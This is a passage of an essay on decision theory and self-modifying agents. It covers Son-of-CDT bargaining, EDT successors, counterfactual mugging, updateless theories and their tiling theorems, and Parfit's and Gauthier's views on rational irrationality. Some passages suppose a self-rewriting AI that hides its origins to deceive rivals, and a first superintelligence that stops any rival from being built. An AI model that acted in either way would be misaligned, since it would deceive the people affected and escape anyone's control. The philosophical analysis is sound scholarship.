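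Yudkowsky said that it couldn't. In his view the rival will ignore the attempt, because it has worked out from the parent's reasoning what sort of successor the parent would build, and has fixed its demand to suit. The parent doesn't think it can influence that calculation. It therefore compares a stubborn successor, which never gives away more than half, with a flexible one, which gives away more when it has to:

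| | Rival will accept $5 | Rival will accept only $9.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn successor | $5 | $0 |
| Flexible successor | $5 | $0.01 |

The flexible successor gets one cent more than the stubborn one if the rival demands $9.99, and the same amount if the rival accepts $5. So the parent builds the flexible successor, the rival foresees this and demands $9.99, and the successor gets one cent. If the parent had been disposed to build the stubborn one, the rival would have foreseen that and accepted $5. The agent therefore ends up with $4.99 less than it would have had with that disposition, and its successor will make the same choice if it gets a chance to rewrite itself.

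This argument holds even though the rival doesn't exist yet. A rival built years later could still reconstruct how the parent reasoned, either from an old copy of the code or from a general understanding of CDT. The parent's rewrite would happen before this reconstruction but wouldn't affect it.

Yudkowsky gives a reason for the rival to care how the successor became stubborn. He considers a robot whose code rejects any offer below $9 out of $10, and suggests offering it $9 at most 55% of the time, at least if somebody designed it. The robot then gets at most $4.95 on average, slightly less than half, so nobody profits from building such robots. A field that yields disappointingly little grain is different because no one made it that way to get a better deal, and a farmer who refused the harvest would only go hungry.

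This gives a bargainer a good reason to look into its opponent's origins, but it doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's figure of $9.99. His rule makes designed stubbornness unprofitable and still leaves the robot with nearly half the money. A successor that asks for no more than half isn't trying to take anything extra. Yudkowsky also sketches, without a formal derivation, how two LDT agents with slightly different ideas of fairness might bargain. The responder would accept $5 and reject lower offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. For example, it would accept $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer would average just under $5. Yudkowsky would need a further argument to show that a CDT agent's successor couldn't get similar terms.

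Other theories can lose to stubborn opponents too. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The proof-searching agent that can't be blackmailed therefore gets only $1 of the $10, so starting with a better theory than CDT doesn't guarantee a good bargain.

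### Who counts as a successor

Cohen next replied that the rival needs a way to decide whom to treat like this. It can't target every agent that came into existence after a CDT agent, because human causal decision theorists have already existed and the rule would cover everyone from now on. He asked whether a rival would offer one cent to an LDT machine whose human creator had a CDT ancestor.

Narrower rules have similar problems. If the rival targeted agents whose goals resemble those of some earlier CDT agent, it would target any machine with humanlike goals, because some humans have followed CDT. If it targeted agents that a CDT agent deliberately made, the parent could evade the rule by building an intermediary to build the successor. Extending the rule to whatever those agents deliberately made, and so on, would prevent this, but the rule would then cover any machine with even one causal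 decision theorist among its engineers.

Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, that CDT agents in general would tend to build. On this view the rival can recognise the algorithm without tracing any agent's history.

Cohen wasn't persuaded. He said the successor could be anything, because what the parent builds depends on which adversaries it expects. The parent will consider every agent it could create, and if the adversary would treat any of them fairly, the parent will create that one.

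Cohen has the stronger argument here. If the rival's treatment depends on which algorithm the successor runs, the parent can get better treatment by choosing a different algorithm, and CDT fully accounts for such effects. The rival can prevent this only by ignoring the algorithm and judging the successor by its ancestry, which requires the rule that Cohen asked for. It would then also be penalising agents for their history rather than for anything they do. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair when they claim that FDT does better than its competitors.

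But the objection doesn't help the agent in Retro Blackmail. The researcher has that program's code and predicts how it will respond to his demand after any rewriting, so he doesn't need a rule about successors. If it would refuse, he leaves it alone, whatever its ancestry. A rival who had the parent's code and knew enough about what had happened since could bargain in the same way. Cohen's argument therefore makes it doubtful that strangers could exploit every descendant of every CDT agent, but each agent is still exposed to anyone who can follow its history from the original code onwards.

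His point about expected adversaries also matters when the successor can't tell its rivals apart. Suppose a fraction s of them look at the successor's current code and accept $5 if the successor is stubborn, but demand $9.99 if it is flexible. The rest fixed their demand at $9.99 long ago. Being stubborn gains $4.99 against a rival that looks and loses one cent against a rival that doesn't, so the parent should build a stubborn successor if s is greater than 1 in 500. Rivals can make the parent less likely to do this by demanding less. If every $9.99 demand were $9 instead, being stubborn would pay only if s were greater than 1 in 5.

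### Hidden origins and absent rivals

Linda Linsefors pointed out in the discussion that Yudkowsky was assuming the rival knew the successor's history. The successor could hide that history, perhaps by making the rival believe that it had always been something like an LDT agent, or by leaving the rival unsure. With the right rewrite, the successor would then not be exploitable. CDT can recommend this without any change of principle, because an act can affect what a rival believes.

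This shows that the weakness depends on what other agents can find out. Concealment offers no protection against the researcher, who already has the code. A rival that knows about the trick may also distrust any agent that claims to have followed LDT from the start, including those that have. Concealment also takes resources that an agent with a better starting program could have spent on its goals.

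Cohen's remaining objection was that the first superintelligent agent, if unrestricted, would gain a decisive advantage and prevent any challenger from being built. Yudkowsky's argument that a rewrite comes too late does not apply here, because there would be no rival to make a demand. Yudkowsky had conceded that a CDT agent might be adequate for a limited task, provided that it thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, and was neither generally superintelligent nor free to modify itself. Cohen's agent would have none of these restrictions and would have to keep every possible rival from appearing.

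If the agent succeeded, its weakness to blackmail would not harm it. Some critics of CDT think the agent would still lose something, because it could never cooperate with similar agents too far away for any signal to reach. A causal decision theorist won't count that as a loss, since she thinks nothing anyone does here affects what happens there.

### A loss that CDT leaves in place

A CDT agent that found an error in its arithmetic would fix it, because it could foresee better results from doing so. In Retro Blackmail, it has no such reason to change its code. The agent can know that it is going to lose $100 million, that a program with the same preferences would lose nothing, and that it is free to install that program. It still keeps its code, because installing the program now would not cause the researcher to hold back the virus. The agent does worse by its own preferences because it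 started out with CDT. Greater intelligence wouldn't lead it to correct this, because it has calculated correctly by CDT's standard.

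## An evidential agent that rewrites itself

In Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent does not install the patch, because nothing it does to itself can change the code the researcher already has. An EDT agent would install it, because it judges each option by what it should expect given that it takes that option. Since the researcher is always right, an agent that installs the patch should expect that he foresaw a refusal and never released the virus. Given that it does not install the patch, it should expect to lose $100 million.

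This only works while the agent doesn't know what the researcher did. If the virus has already arrived, installing the patch can't be evidence that he held it back, and refusing would cost an extra $50 million, so the EDT agent pays. An EDT agent recalculates with new probabilities whenever it learns something, and a policy it had judged excellent can then look worthless. An agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite itself.

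### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. In Nesov's version, the coin has already landed tails when the agent first hears of the deal, and the deal will never come up again.

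An EDT agent that did hear of it in advance would do these sums:

| | Value before the toss | Value once the agent has seen tails |
|---|---|---|
| Paying on tails | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refusing on tails | $0 | $0 |

The agent believes the same things about Omega in both columns. Its willingness to pay is still strong evidence of what Omega would have done on heads, but heads now has probability zero, so the $10,000 adds nothing to the sum. The agent wants in advance to be one that pays, but it refuses when Omega asks.

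Nesov points out that, with enough notice, the agent could sign a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay. Paying would then be cheaper than refusing on tails. The agent could also commit to paying by rewriting itself, which requires no third party.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues for accepting all this while still holding that an agent with no warning should refuse. EDT ranks the available acts, and an agent that has bound itself to pay can no longer refuse, so its earlier and later judgements don't conflict. According to the essay, an agent "born into" the situation has no reason to choose as if the world where the coin landed heads might still exist, because it doesn't. On this view, a rewrite changes the agent's procedure and leaves EDT in place as the criterion.

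### The policy that EDT ranks highest

The rule for the successor looks much like the CDT agent's rule. Let K be everything the agent knows at time t. Then:

successor at t = the policy π that maximises Σ P(o | install π at t, and K) × U(o).

The CDT agent imagined intervening to set its policy while leaving everything causally upstream unchanged. The EDT agent instead treats its installing a policy as evidence, and asks what else is likely to be true if it installs that policy.

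This moves the cutoff. Suppose Omega tosses the coin in a closed room at 6am, and the agent can rewrite itself at 7am without having learned the result. The agent still gives heads a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and the agent installs it. If it glimpsed tails through the door at 6:30, the same policy is worth minus $100, and it installs a policy of refusing. The successor therefore pays for tosses that its parent hadn't observed by 7am and refuses for those it had, whereas son-of-CDT's choice would depend on whether the rewrite affected Omega's prediction.

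Even if a rumour had made the parent 90% confident of tails, a policy of paying would still be worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Paying stops being worthwhile only when the parent is more than about 99% confident of tails. Whatever the successor learns after 7am makes no difference.

An EDT agent should even pay to stay ignorant until it has rewritten itself. If it looks at the coin first, it will refuse on tails, Omega will have predicted that, and the agent will get nothing however the coin lands. Rewriting first is worth $4,950, so the agent should pay up to that much to have somebody cover the coin. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a similar loss in bargaining. Two agents who each have a 50% chance of gaining power might both benefit from a deal in which whoever gains it helps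 the other. If one of them learns before committing that she will gain power, she no longer has a reason to take part.

### The parent's correlations

Omega predicts what the agent will do. Another agent might be likely to act the same way without predicting the first agent's choice, because the two reason alike. Finnveden studies which successor an EDT agent would install if this similarity were the only link between agents' choices, and argues that the successor would not act on its own similarities to others.

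In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them. Each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. Alice can install a program that always defects, or an updateless EDT program, which keeps Alice's original probabilities but conditions them on its *own* act. She thinks Bob is equally likely to install either, and that two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. She also thinks her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his program will do.

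The updateless program would cooperate. Its cooperation is evidence that Bob's program, if also updateless, will cooperate, so cooperating is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, while defecting is worth about $0. But Alice is choosing which program to install, and whichever she installs, she expects Bob's side to send her $10 with probability about one half. The defector is then worth $5 to her and the updateless program $4, so she installs the defector.

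If Alice had thought that Bob was likely to choose as she did, installing a cooperator would have been evidence that he would install one too. It would have been worth the dollar if it raised the probability of his side sending money by more than ten percentage points. The successor therefore tries to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with when it chose, even if the successor's own correlations are different. Finnveden expects this to hold generally but doesn't prove it. If each side could see what the other had installed, Alice would do much better with the updateless program.

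The successor may also want to investigate its parent's correlations. Suppose Alice regards her choice as evidence about Bob's, Bob regards his as evidence about Carol's, and Carol regards hers as evidence about Alice's, but none of this holds in reverse. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, and each transfer raises the probability of the matching transfer by 0.5. If Alice sends money to Bob, she gets evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit her. She does best by sending it to Carol, the person whose choices are evidence about hers, because this is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

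Suppose tests costing 10 cents each can show whether each of these links is perfect or absent, which are equally likely. If Alice pays Carol only when Carol's choice is evidence about her own, she spends 60 cents on average. She still expects $1.50 from Bob, who runs the matching test on his link with Alice, so the policy is worth $0.90. If she pays only when her own choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob will copy that policy and often send nothing, so it is worth only $0.15. An EDT agent would therefore want its successor to find out whose choices had been evidence about the parent's. To do this, the successor must set aside its knowledge of what the parent chose, because given that knowledge, every correlation with the parent's choice would be zero.

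### Three agents in four problems

The table compares an updateless agent that has run FDT from the start with the successors of a CDT agent and an EDT agent that both rewrote themselves at time t. All three have the same preferences, and each can follow any policy.

| Problem | Successor of CDT | Successor of EDT | Updateless FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a prediction made after t | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes |
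| Newcomb's problem, with a prediction made before t and the contents unseen | Two-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin beyond causal reach | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Counterfactual mugging, with tails seen before t | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

All three agents agree about a later prediction, provided the predictor studies the agent as it is after t: each compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. The CDT parent counts the prediction as an effect of the rewrite, the EDT parent counts the rewrite as evidence about the prediction, and the FDT agent treats the prediction as depending on the function it runs. The entries also hold only if no other predictor, such as the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, rewards two-boxers.

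When the prediction came before t, the CDT parent holds the probability of a full box fixed, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. For the EDT parent, the expected payoffs are still $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing if the predictor could work out from the old code how the agent would rewrite itself. The parent must also not yet know what it will install, and have no other information that makes its choice useless as evidence. Eells thought that a self-aware agent would have such information, and if he was right, the EDT entry changes to two-boxing. The entry also changes if the parent looked into the box before t. Having seen the million, it would install a policy of taking both boxes, while an FDT agent would leave the $1,000 behind.

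The twin started with the same program as the agent and has the same chance to rewrite itself, but is too far away for any signal to arrive in time. The CDT parent can't affect the twin's move, so it installs defection, as it would against a copy made before the rewrite. Suppose the EDT parent thinks that, whichever policy it installs, the twin will install the same one with probability m. Cooperating is then worth 2m and defecting 3 − 2m, so the parent installs cooperation if m is above 75%. If its choice were no evidence about the twin's, as in Alice's case, it would install defection. The FDT agent cooperates if the twin's move comes from the same function as its own.

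Both parents in the last row already know that the coin landed tails, so neither causal nor evidential reasoning can give the $10,000 any weight, and both install a policy of refusing. The FDT agent evaluates its policy from before the toss, calculates an expected value of $4,950 for paying, and pays. That entry assumes that the agent started with a probability of about one half for heads and that it treats Omega's prediction as an output of its own function.

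The agents' behaviour in the four problems is enough to tell them apart, however long ago they rewrote themselves. A CDT agent's successor is indifferent to whatever the rewrite couldn't affect, while an EDT agent's successor is indifferent to possibilities that the original agent had already ruled out.

### Why an updateless policy keeps itself

The EDT agent's successor is a fixed point for the same reason Son-of-CDT is. The successor would judge any replacement by its parent's probabilities at t, so a replacement could at best tie with its current policy.

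Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turn this reasoning into proofs about Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Dai's later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy in one go, using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(U | my policy is π).

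The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only a form of fairness, that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it. For example, instead of altering its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and later act as the alteration would have made it act. By assumption, the two policies have the same value, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

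Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want an agent that can trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, is closer to this because it chooses one act at a time, as each observation arrives, though it still uses the original probabilities.

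Choosing one act at a time can go wrong. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing for a mixture. If it starts out thinking that its other self will press green with a probability below one third, pressing red looks better, and it may end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that problems like this never arise, which the authors call unjustifiable. A more informative theorem replaces that assumption with five others:

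- The agent is certain that it decides by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will decide.
- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying itself to do something is worth the same as pretending to modify itself when it was going to do that thing anyway.
- The agent expects the act it will later choose to be worth at least as much as the best act it could pick out now.
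- The agent is certain that whichever later act is best on its own is also best in combination with its present act.

The proof starts with some self-modification that forces a later act. By the fairness assumption, this modification is worth the same as pretending to modify oneself and then performing that act. That combination can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary act now and some act later. Since the agent trusts itself to choose the later act well, it expects to do at least as well by taking the best ordinary act and leaving the later choice open. So it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

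Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as severe. They also think it is too strong to assume that the agent has faith in its later choices, and compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper as an incremental improvement. The follow-up drops the special class of modifications that always work and lets every act have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

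The theorems don't apply to Alice because her choice violates the fairness assumption, which requires that committing to an act in advance be exactly as good news as performing it later. If she installs a defector, she learns nothing about Bob's program and expects $5. If she only pretends to install one, and her updateless program then itself defects, she should conclude that Bob's program has almost certainly defected too, and she expects about $0. The two courses of action look the same from outside, but they are evidence of different things.

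### Many fixed points

Demski and colleagues suggest treating stability as a test of rationality, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. CDT and EDT both fail this test. But a great many updateless policies pass it, and they disagree with each other.

Two otherwise identical EDT agents can disagree because they rewrote themselves at different times, like the CDT agents that did so at 7am and at noon. An EDT agent that rewrote itself before seeing Omega's coin land tails will always pay, and one that did so afterwards will always refuse.

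Different prior probabilities have the same effect. One reader of Nesov's post invented a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would have *refused* to pay Omega. Suppose an agent is about to meet one of the two and assigns probability p to meeting No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. Suppose two updateless agents start with probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both then meet Omega after the coin has landed tails. Although both now know that they haven't met No-mega, the first pays and the second refuses, and no later evidence about how common No-megas are will make them agree.

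A third source of disagreement is how the agent works out what would follow from a policy. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* uses "updateless CDT" and "updateless EDT" for the policy that an agent following each theory would choose as soon as it came into existence. (This "updateless EDT" conditions on the parent's choice of a policy, unlike the program that Alice turned down.) Even if two such agents were created at the same time with the same prior probabilities, updateless CDT would take both boxes and updateless EDT would take one when the predictor had studied their designs before they were built.

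None of this would show in most situations. Demski and colleagues give the example of a biased coin, whose bias the agent can estimate by watching practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 on tails and offers $100 on heads. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, an updateless agent pays when its estimate for tails is below 10/11, just as if it had updated on those tosses. If Omega's payment instead depends on what the agent would do across every series of practice tosses it might have seen, the agent ignores the practice tosses and pays. An updateless agent departs from ordinary updating only when its act after one observation affects how well it does after other observations, or how likely they are. Where nobody predicts or imitates the agent in that way, two updateless agents with the same original probabilities will usually act alike, even if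 they started at different times.

### How early to start

An agent that starts earlier protects itself against more predictors, because fewer of them will have acted on something it had already learned. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), supporters of updateless theories disagree about how far back to go. The strongest view is that the agent should honour every commitment it would have made even before it existed, in case somebody reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it.

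But at that point the agent knew nothing about the universe. An ordinary agent can hope that evidence will correct its mistaken prior beliefs, but an updateless agent keeps using those beliefs to weigh its policies. The essay raises a greater concern about mathematics. If the agent also keeps its early beliefs about logical facts, it could follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

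A reader of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) questions whether this problem is special to updateless theories. An ordinary Bayesian might start out convinced that a God will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The comparison is fair for beliefs that no evidence could test, but it doesn't cover No-mega. An ordinary agent drops No-mega from its calculations once it sees Omega, while an updateless agent still includes it.

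The 2025 essay favors the successor that an EDT agent creates by committing itself using everything it knows at the time. The successor would do well in the Newcomb-like problems the agent anticipated, which is all anyone can reasonably ask, according to the essay. However, an agent that can rewrite itself at the moment of its creation knows almost nothing then either. Still, it may have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that a rewrite would help, and it can use what it has learned by then. The essay also warns that an EDT agent might modify itself in increasingly arcane ways and end up with a policy nobody can understand. This danger is greatest for an agent that patches itself piecemeal, because it will keep finding reasons for another patch as long as any part of it still runs on EDT.

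Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, had a related complaint about theories with names like "Son of X". To learn what such an agent does, we have to work out what X would turn itself into, and we probably understand the result much less well than we understand X. He also found the idea unmotivated, since anyone who had a good reason to like the successor would describe it directly. Someone asked in reply why this should matter to a person deciding whether to build X, since if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. It is true that a successor adds no new reason for distrust. But this won't reassure someone who thinks CDT is wrong about predictions made before the rewrite, because the successor treats those predictions the same way CDT does.

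Garrabrant nevertheless argued that the successor and the updateless agent are the same in one important setting. Suppose an agent can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi but will have more computing power later. It can choose now which program it will run then, including what the program should do for each possible digit. The later agent is its successor, and is also updateless about the digit, because it follows a policy that the earlier agent chose before knowing the digit.

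The starting time then becomes an amount of computation, and Wei Dai pointed out that there may be no good amount. An early agent that has computed too little will guess poorly about mathematics and may lock in a terrible policy, while one that has computed too much will have learned facts that weaken its bargaining position. If several groups are building such agents, each has an incentive to give its agent less time to think, so that the agent commits itself before the others do.

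The decision theorist Martín Soto doubts that real agents would choose a policy for all time. Building a successor, he says, amounts to committing to a policy for the future, and only a completely updateless agent would build a successor identical to itself. But it isn't clear how anyone's present state of mind could settle what to do in every future situation. A chess player may plan a move and later discover that the rules don't allow it. Soto thinks that real agents are closer to a pair of reasoners, in which a small one recommends policies to a larger one and learns much more slowly than the larger one does. Such an agent might keep paying Omega long after seeing tails, and then change its mind.

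## A person who takes a drug to become irrational

Every agent so far has exchanged one way of calculating for another, but people can sometimes gain by ceasing to calculate at all. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. If the man hands it over, the robber still has a reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. If the man ignores the threat, the robber may kill one child to show that he means it. But the man remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on threats and bargaining by the economist Thomas Schelling, and he has a drug within reach that makes people very irrational for a short time.

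The man drinks the drug and is soon reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. Torture doesn't work either, since the man says he is in agony and asks for more. No threat can now make the man open the safe, so the robber can only run. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because the man is in no state to note down the number of the robber's car.

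Parfit holds that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory. The man might hurt himself or his children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, and this risk is small compared with the one he faced before. His actions under the drug are still irrational, and Parfit calls this combination "rational irrationality". CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking the drug, so followers of all three would end up in the same raving state. Once it wore off, they would disagree about Newcomb's problem as before.

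One might say that the drugged man isn't really choosing anything, but Kate, the writer in Parfit's other example, acts voluntarily and with a clear head. She believes that it is irrational to do what makes her life less happy. Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and it often drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed, which she thinks is irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse overall, so by her own theory she should keep the desire. She regularly acts against her criterion of rationality, though the criterion never changes.

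### Gauthier's reply

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to perform the acts that express it. He wanted to show that rational people, each maximising her own expected utility, must act morally. Suppose people can read each other's characters, and two of them could make an agreement with the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who always does what is best for her at the moment will find no partner and get 1, while someone who reliably keeps her word will find a partner and get 2. It is therefore rational to become trustworthy. According to Gauthier, it is then also rational to keep the agreement, even though breaking it would bring 3.

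Parfit's first response was that seeming trustworthy would be better still. But he granted, for the sake of argument, that nobody can deceive anybody, and gave a counterexample in which two people live on a desert island, each transparent to the other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island. He makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses the bomb to make the other his slave. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number.

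She can escape by becoming someone who just as transparently ignores all threats. Suppose that to do this she has to make herself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The change is worth making, because the man has no reason to threaten her if he knows the threat will fail, and she goes free. Then one day he forgets that she ignores threats. He sees a coconut she has just picked and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives it to him. She knows that he means it, but she acts on her new belief and refuses, and they both die.

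Parfit thinks it was rational for her to acquire the belief, because the benefit was great and almost certain. But he calls her refusal irrational, because she died for a coconut and helped nobody by refusing. If he is right, it can be rational to make oneself believe that an act is rational when it isn't. Gauthier was not convinced, and Parfit tried again with the same story, now called "Your Fatal Threat", in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

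Gauthier later narrowed his view. His 1984 theory counted it as rational to carry out a deterrent threat that had failed, but his theory of ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, covered only assurances. One could defend this restriction by asking whether the agent, when she acts, is still better off than if she had never acquired the disposition. The woman who keeps her agreement passes this test because she has 2 instead of 1, while the islander who dies over a coconut fails because she is worse off than she was as a slave. Under this test, it would be rational to leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, since the disposition to leave it is what filled the other box, but not to pay Omega after the coin has landed tails. But anyone who adopts the test has given up the general principle, because the islander's act fails even though her disposition was rational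 to acquire.

The toxin puzzle, in which someone wins a prize for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, raises the same question about intentions. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* examines two arguments that if the intention is rational, so is drinking the toxin. The first treats an intention as a promise to oneself, but the paper argues that intending to do something does not oblige anyone to do it. The second is Gauthier's, which according to the paper does not rule out rational irrationality.

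FDT's supporters reject Parfit's verdict for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing both her and her victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts payment. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. By this reasoning, the islander was right to refuse if lapses of memory like her captor's are rare enough. Gauthier argues that the act is rational because an earlier change of disposition was rational, but an FDT agent needs no earlier change because it assesses the policy when it acts.

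### Should a correct theory recommend itself?

A CDT agent that a predictor has not yet studied will replace its own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because they expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They report that two causal decision theorists, Burgess in a 2004 paper and James Joyce in conversation in 2015, accept the conflict and hold that temporal inconsistency can be rational. On this view, someone who binds herself before the prediction and wants to be released afterwards has applied the same rule both times, but what she can affect has changed.

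Parfit gave a more general defence. He imagined a theory of self-interest whose followers would all do better if they believed something else, so they made themselves stop believing it. He called such a theory *self-effacing*. It hasn't failed by its own standard, since everyone did what it recommended and gained by it. Nobody believes it any longer, but it could still be true. Parfit grants that it is natural to hope the truth is simpler, but denies that we can assume it is.

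Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents get more of what they want. Anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, they say, and if some other theory were correct, loving parents would have to hide the textbooks that taught it. The essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* defends Rachel, a two-boxer who watches Irene take one box and leave with a million. Rachel envies the disposition that led the predictor to fill Irene's box, rather than Irene's choice. She would most like to have had that disposition and then, unpredictably, to have taken both boxes. Parents can likewise want their daughter to have a disposition without thinking that the acts it produces are rational. Parfit's man would have been delighted to learn that his wife had taken the drug, but he wouldn't have concluded that raving is rational.

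Schwarz doubts that FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received a blackmailer's demand for $1, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse are ruined. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how rarely anyone blackmails them. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should include this, but the best design still depends on the agent's environment, where someone might want to punish users of FDT. A commenter objected that a perfect predictor would make CDT's victories impossible. Schwarz answered that his predictors were fallible, and that he preferred to compare results across a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove this comparison was better.

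In one of his cases, FDT seems to do worse than CDT over a lifetime. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent takes his existence as settled, doesn't have children, and lives a better life.

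Schwarz also points out that an agent can get many of FDT's advantages by changing its desires. A proud man who would sooner be ruined than give in to a blackmailer can refuse to pay and still follow CDT. Twins held in separate cells can also cooperate under CDT if they care about each other. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who minds her twin's years as much as her own compares totals. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 either way, so silence never gives a worse total. Neither prisoner has to give up CDT to cooperate, just as Kate didn't have to give up her theory to write good books. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem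 practically never arises in a world like ours.

### Pettigrew's test

Richard Pettigrew has made self-endorsement into a formal test. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) begins with a difficulty about judging decision theories by their results. Maximin, for example, is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Someone who follows it will take 1 for certain over a bet that pays 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. She will also take 1 for certain over a bet that pays 3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. She ends up with 2, although the two bets together would have paid 3 whatever the weather. The rule might make up for this loss in other situations, but weighing losses in some situations against gains in others requires a decision theory. Pettigrew argues that the only way to avoid begging the question is to use the theory under examination.

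So he imagines someone who knows she will choose between two options, with two possible states of the world, but doesn't know the payoffs. She treats the rival decision theories as options and uses one of them to choose among them. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory selects itself. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, doesn't always select itself, and the same is true of nearly all the theories for people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities.

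According to Pettigrew, no theory that fails this test can be correct. If such a theory were correct, everything it classed as impermissible would be impermissible, including using it. But it could hardly be irrational to use a theory that is always right about what is rational. He sets aside theories that are too hard for anyone to compute. He also says that passing is not enough, since a theory that permits every option would pass. Maximin passes too, because the worst possible payoff is the same whichever theory one uses.

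His results assume that the options are independent of the states of the world, so they don't cover Newcomb's problem. The reason why this matters can be seen from why expected utility theory passes. In the simplest case, where the problem that turns up is no evidence about anything else, the value of using a theory T is

V(T) = Σ P(D) × (expected utility of the option that T selects in D),

where D ranges over the problems one might face. Expected utility theory selects the best option in every D, so no rival can have a higher total. The argument depends on P(D) being the same whichever theory one uses. A predictor who has yet to make her guess breaks this link:

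| | Payoff if the box is full | Payoff if the box is empty | Chance of a full box | Value of using the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that selects both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $11,000 |
| Theory that selects one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 99% | $990,000 |

The two-boxing theory earns $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, but $979,000 less overall. It could be right about every choice and still be a bad theory to use, because the predictor reacts to the agent's using it. That would answer Pettigrew's rhetorical question of how it could ever be irrational to use a theory that gives correct verdicts. The question is much harder to answer in his own setting, where a theory affects its user only through the options it selects. Failing to recommend itself is therefore a more serious problem for a risk-weighted theory than for CDT.

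### The missing premise and a demon

"My theory recommends that I abandon it" is a fact about what pays. To get from there to "my theory is false", one needs a further premise:

*If someone who accepts a theory should expect to do better by using or believing a different one, the theory she accepts is false.*

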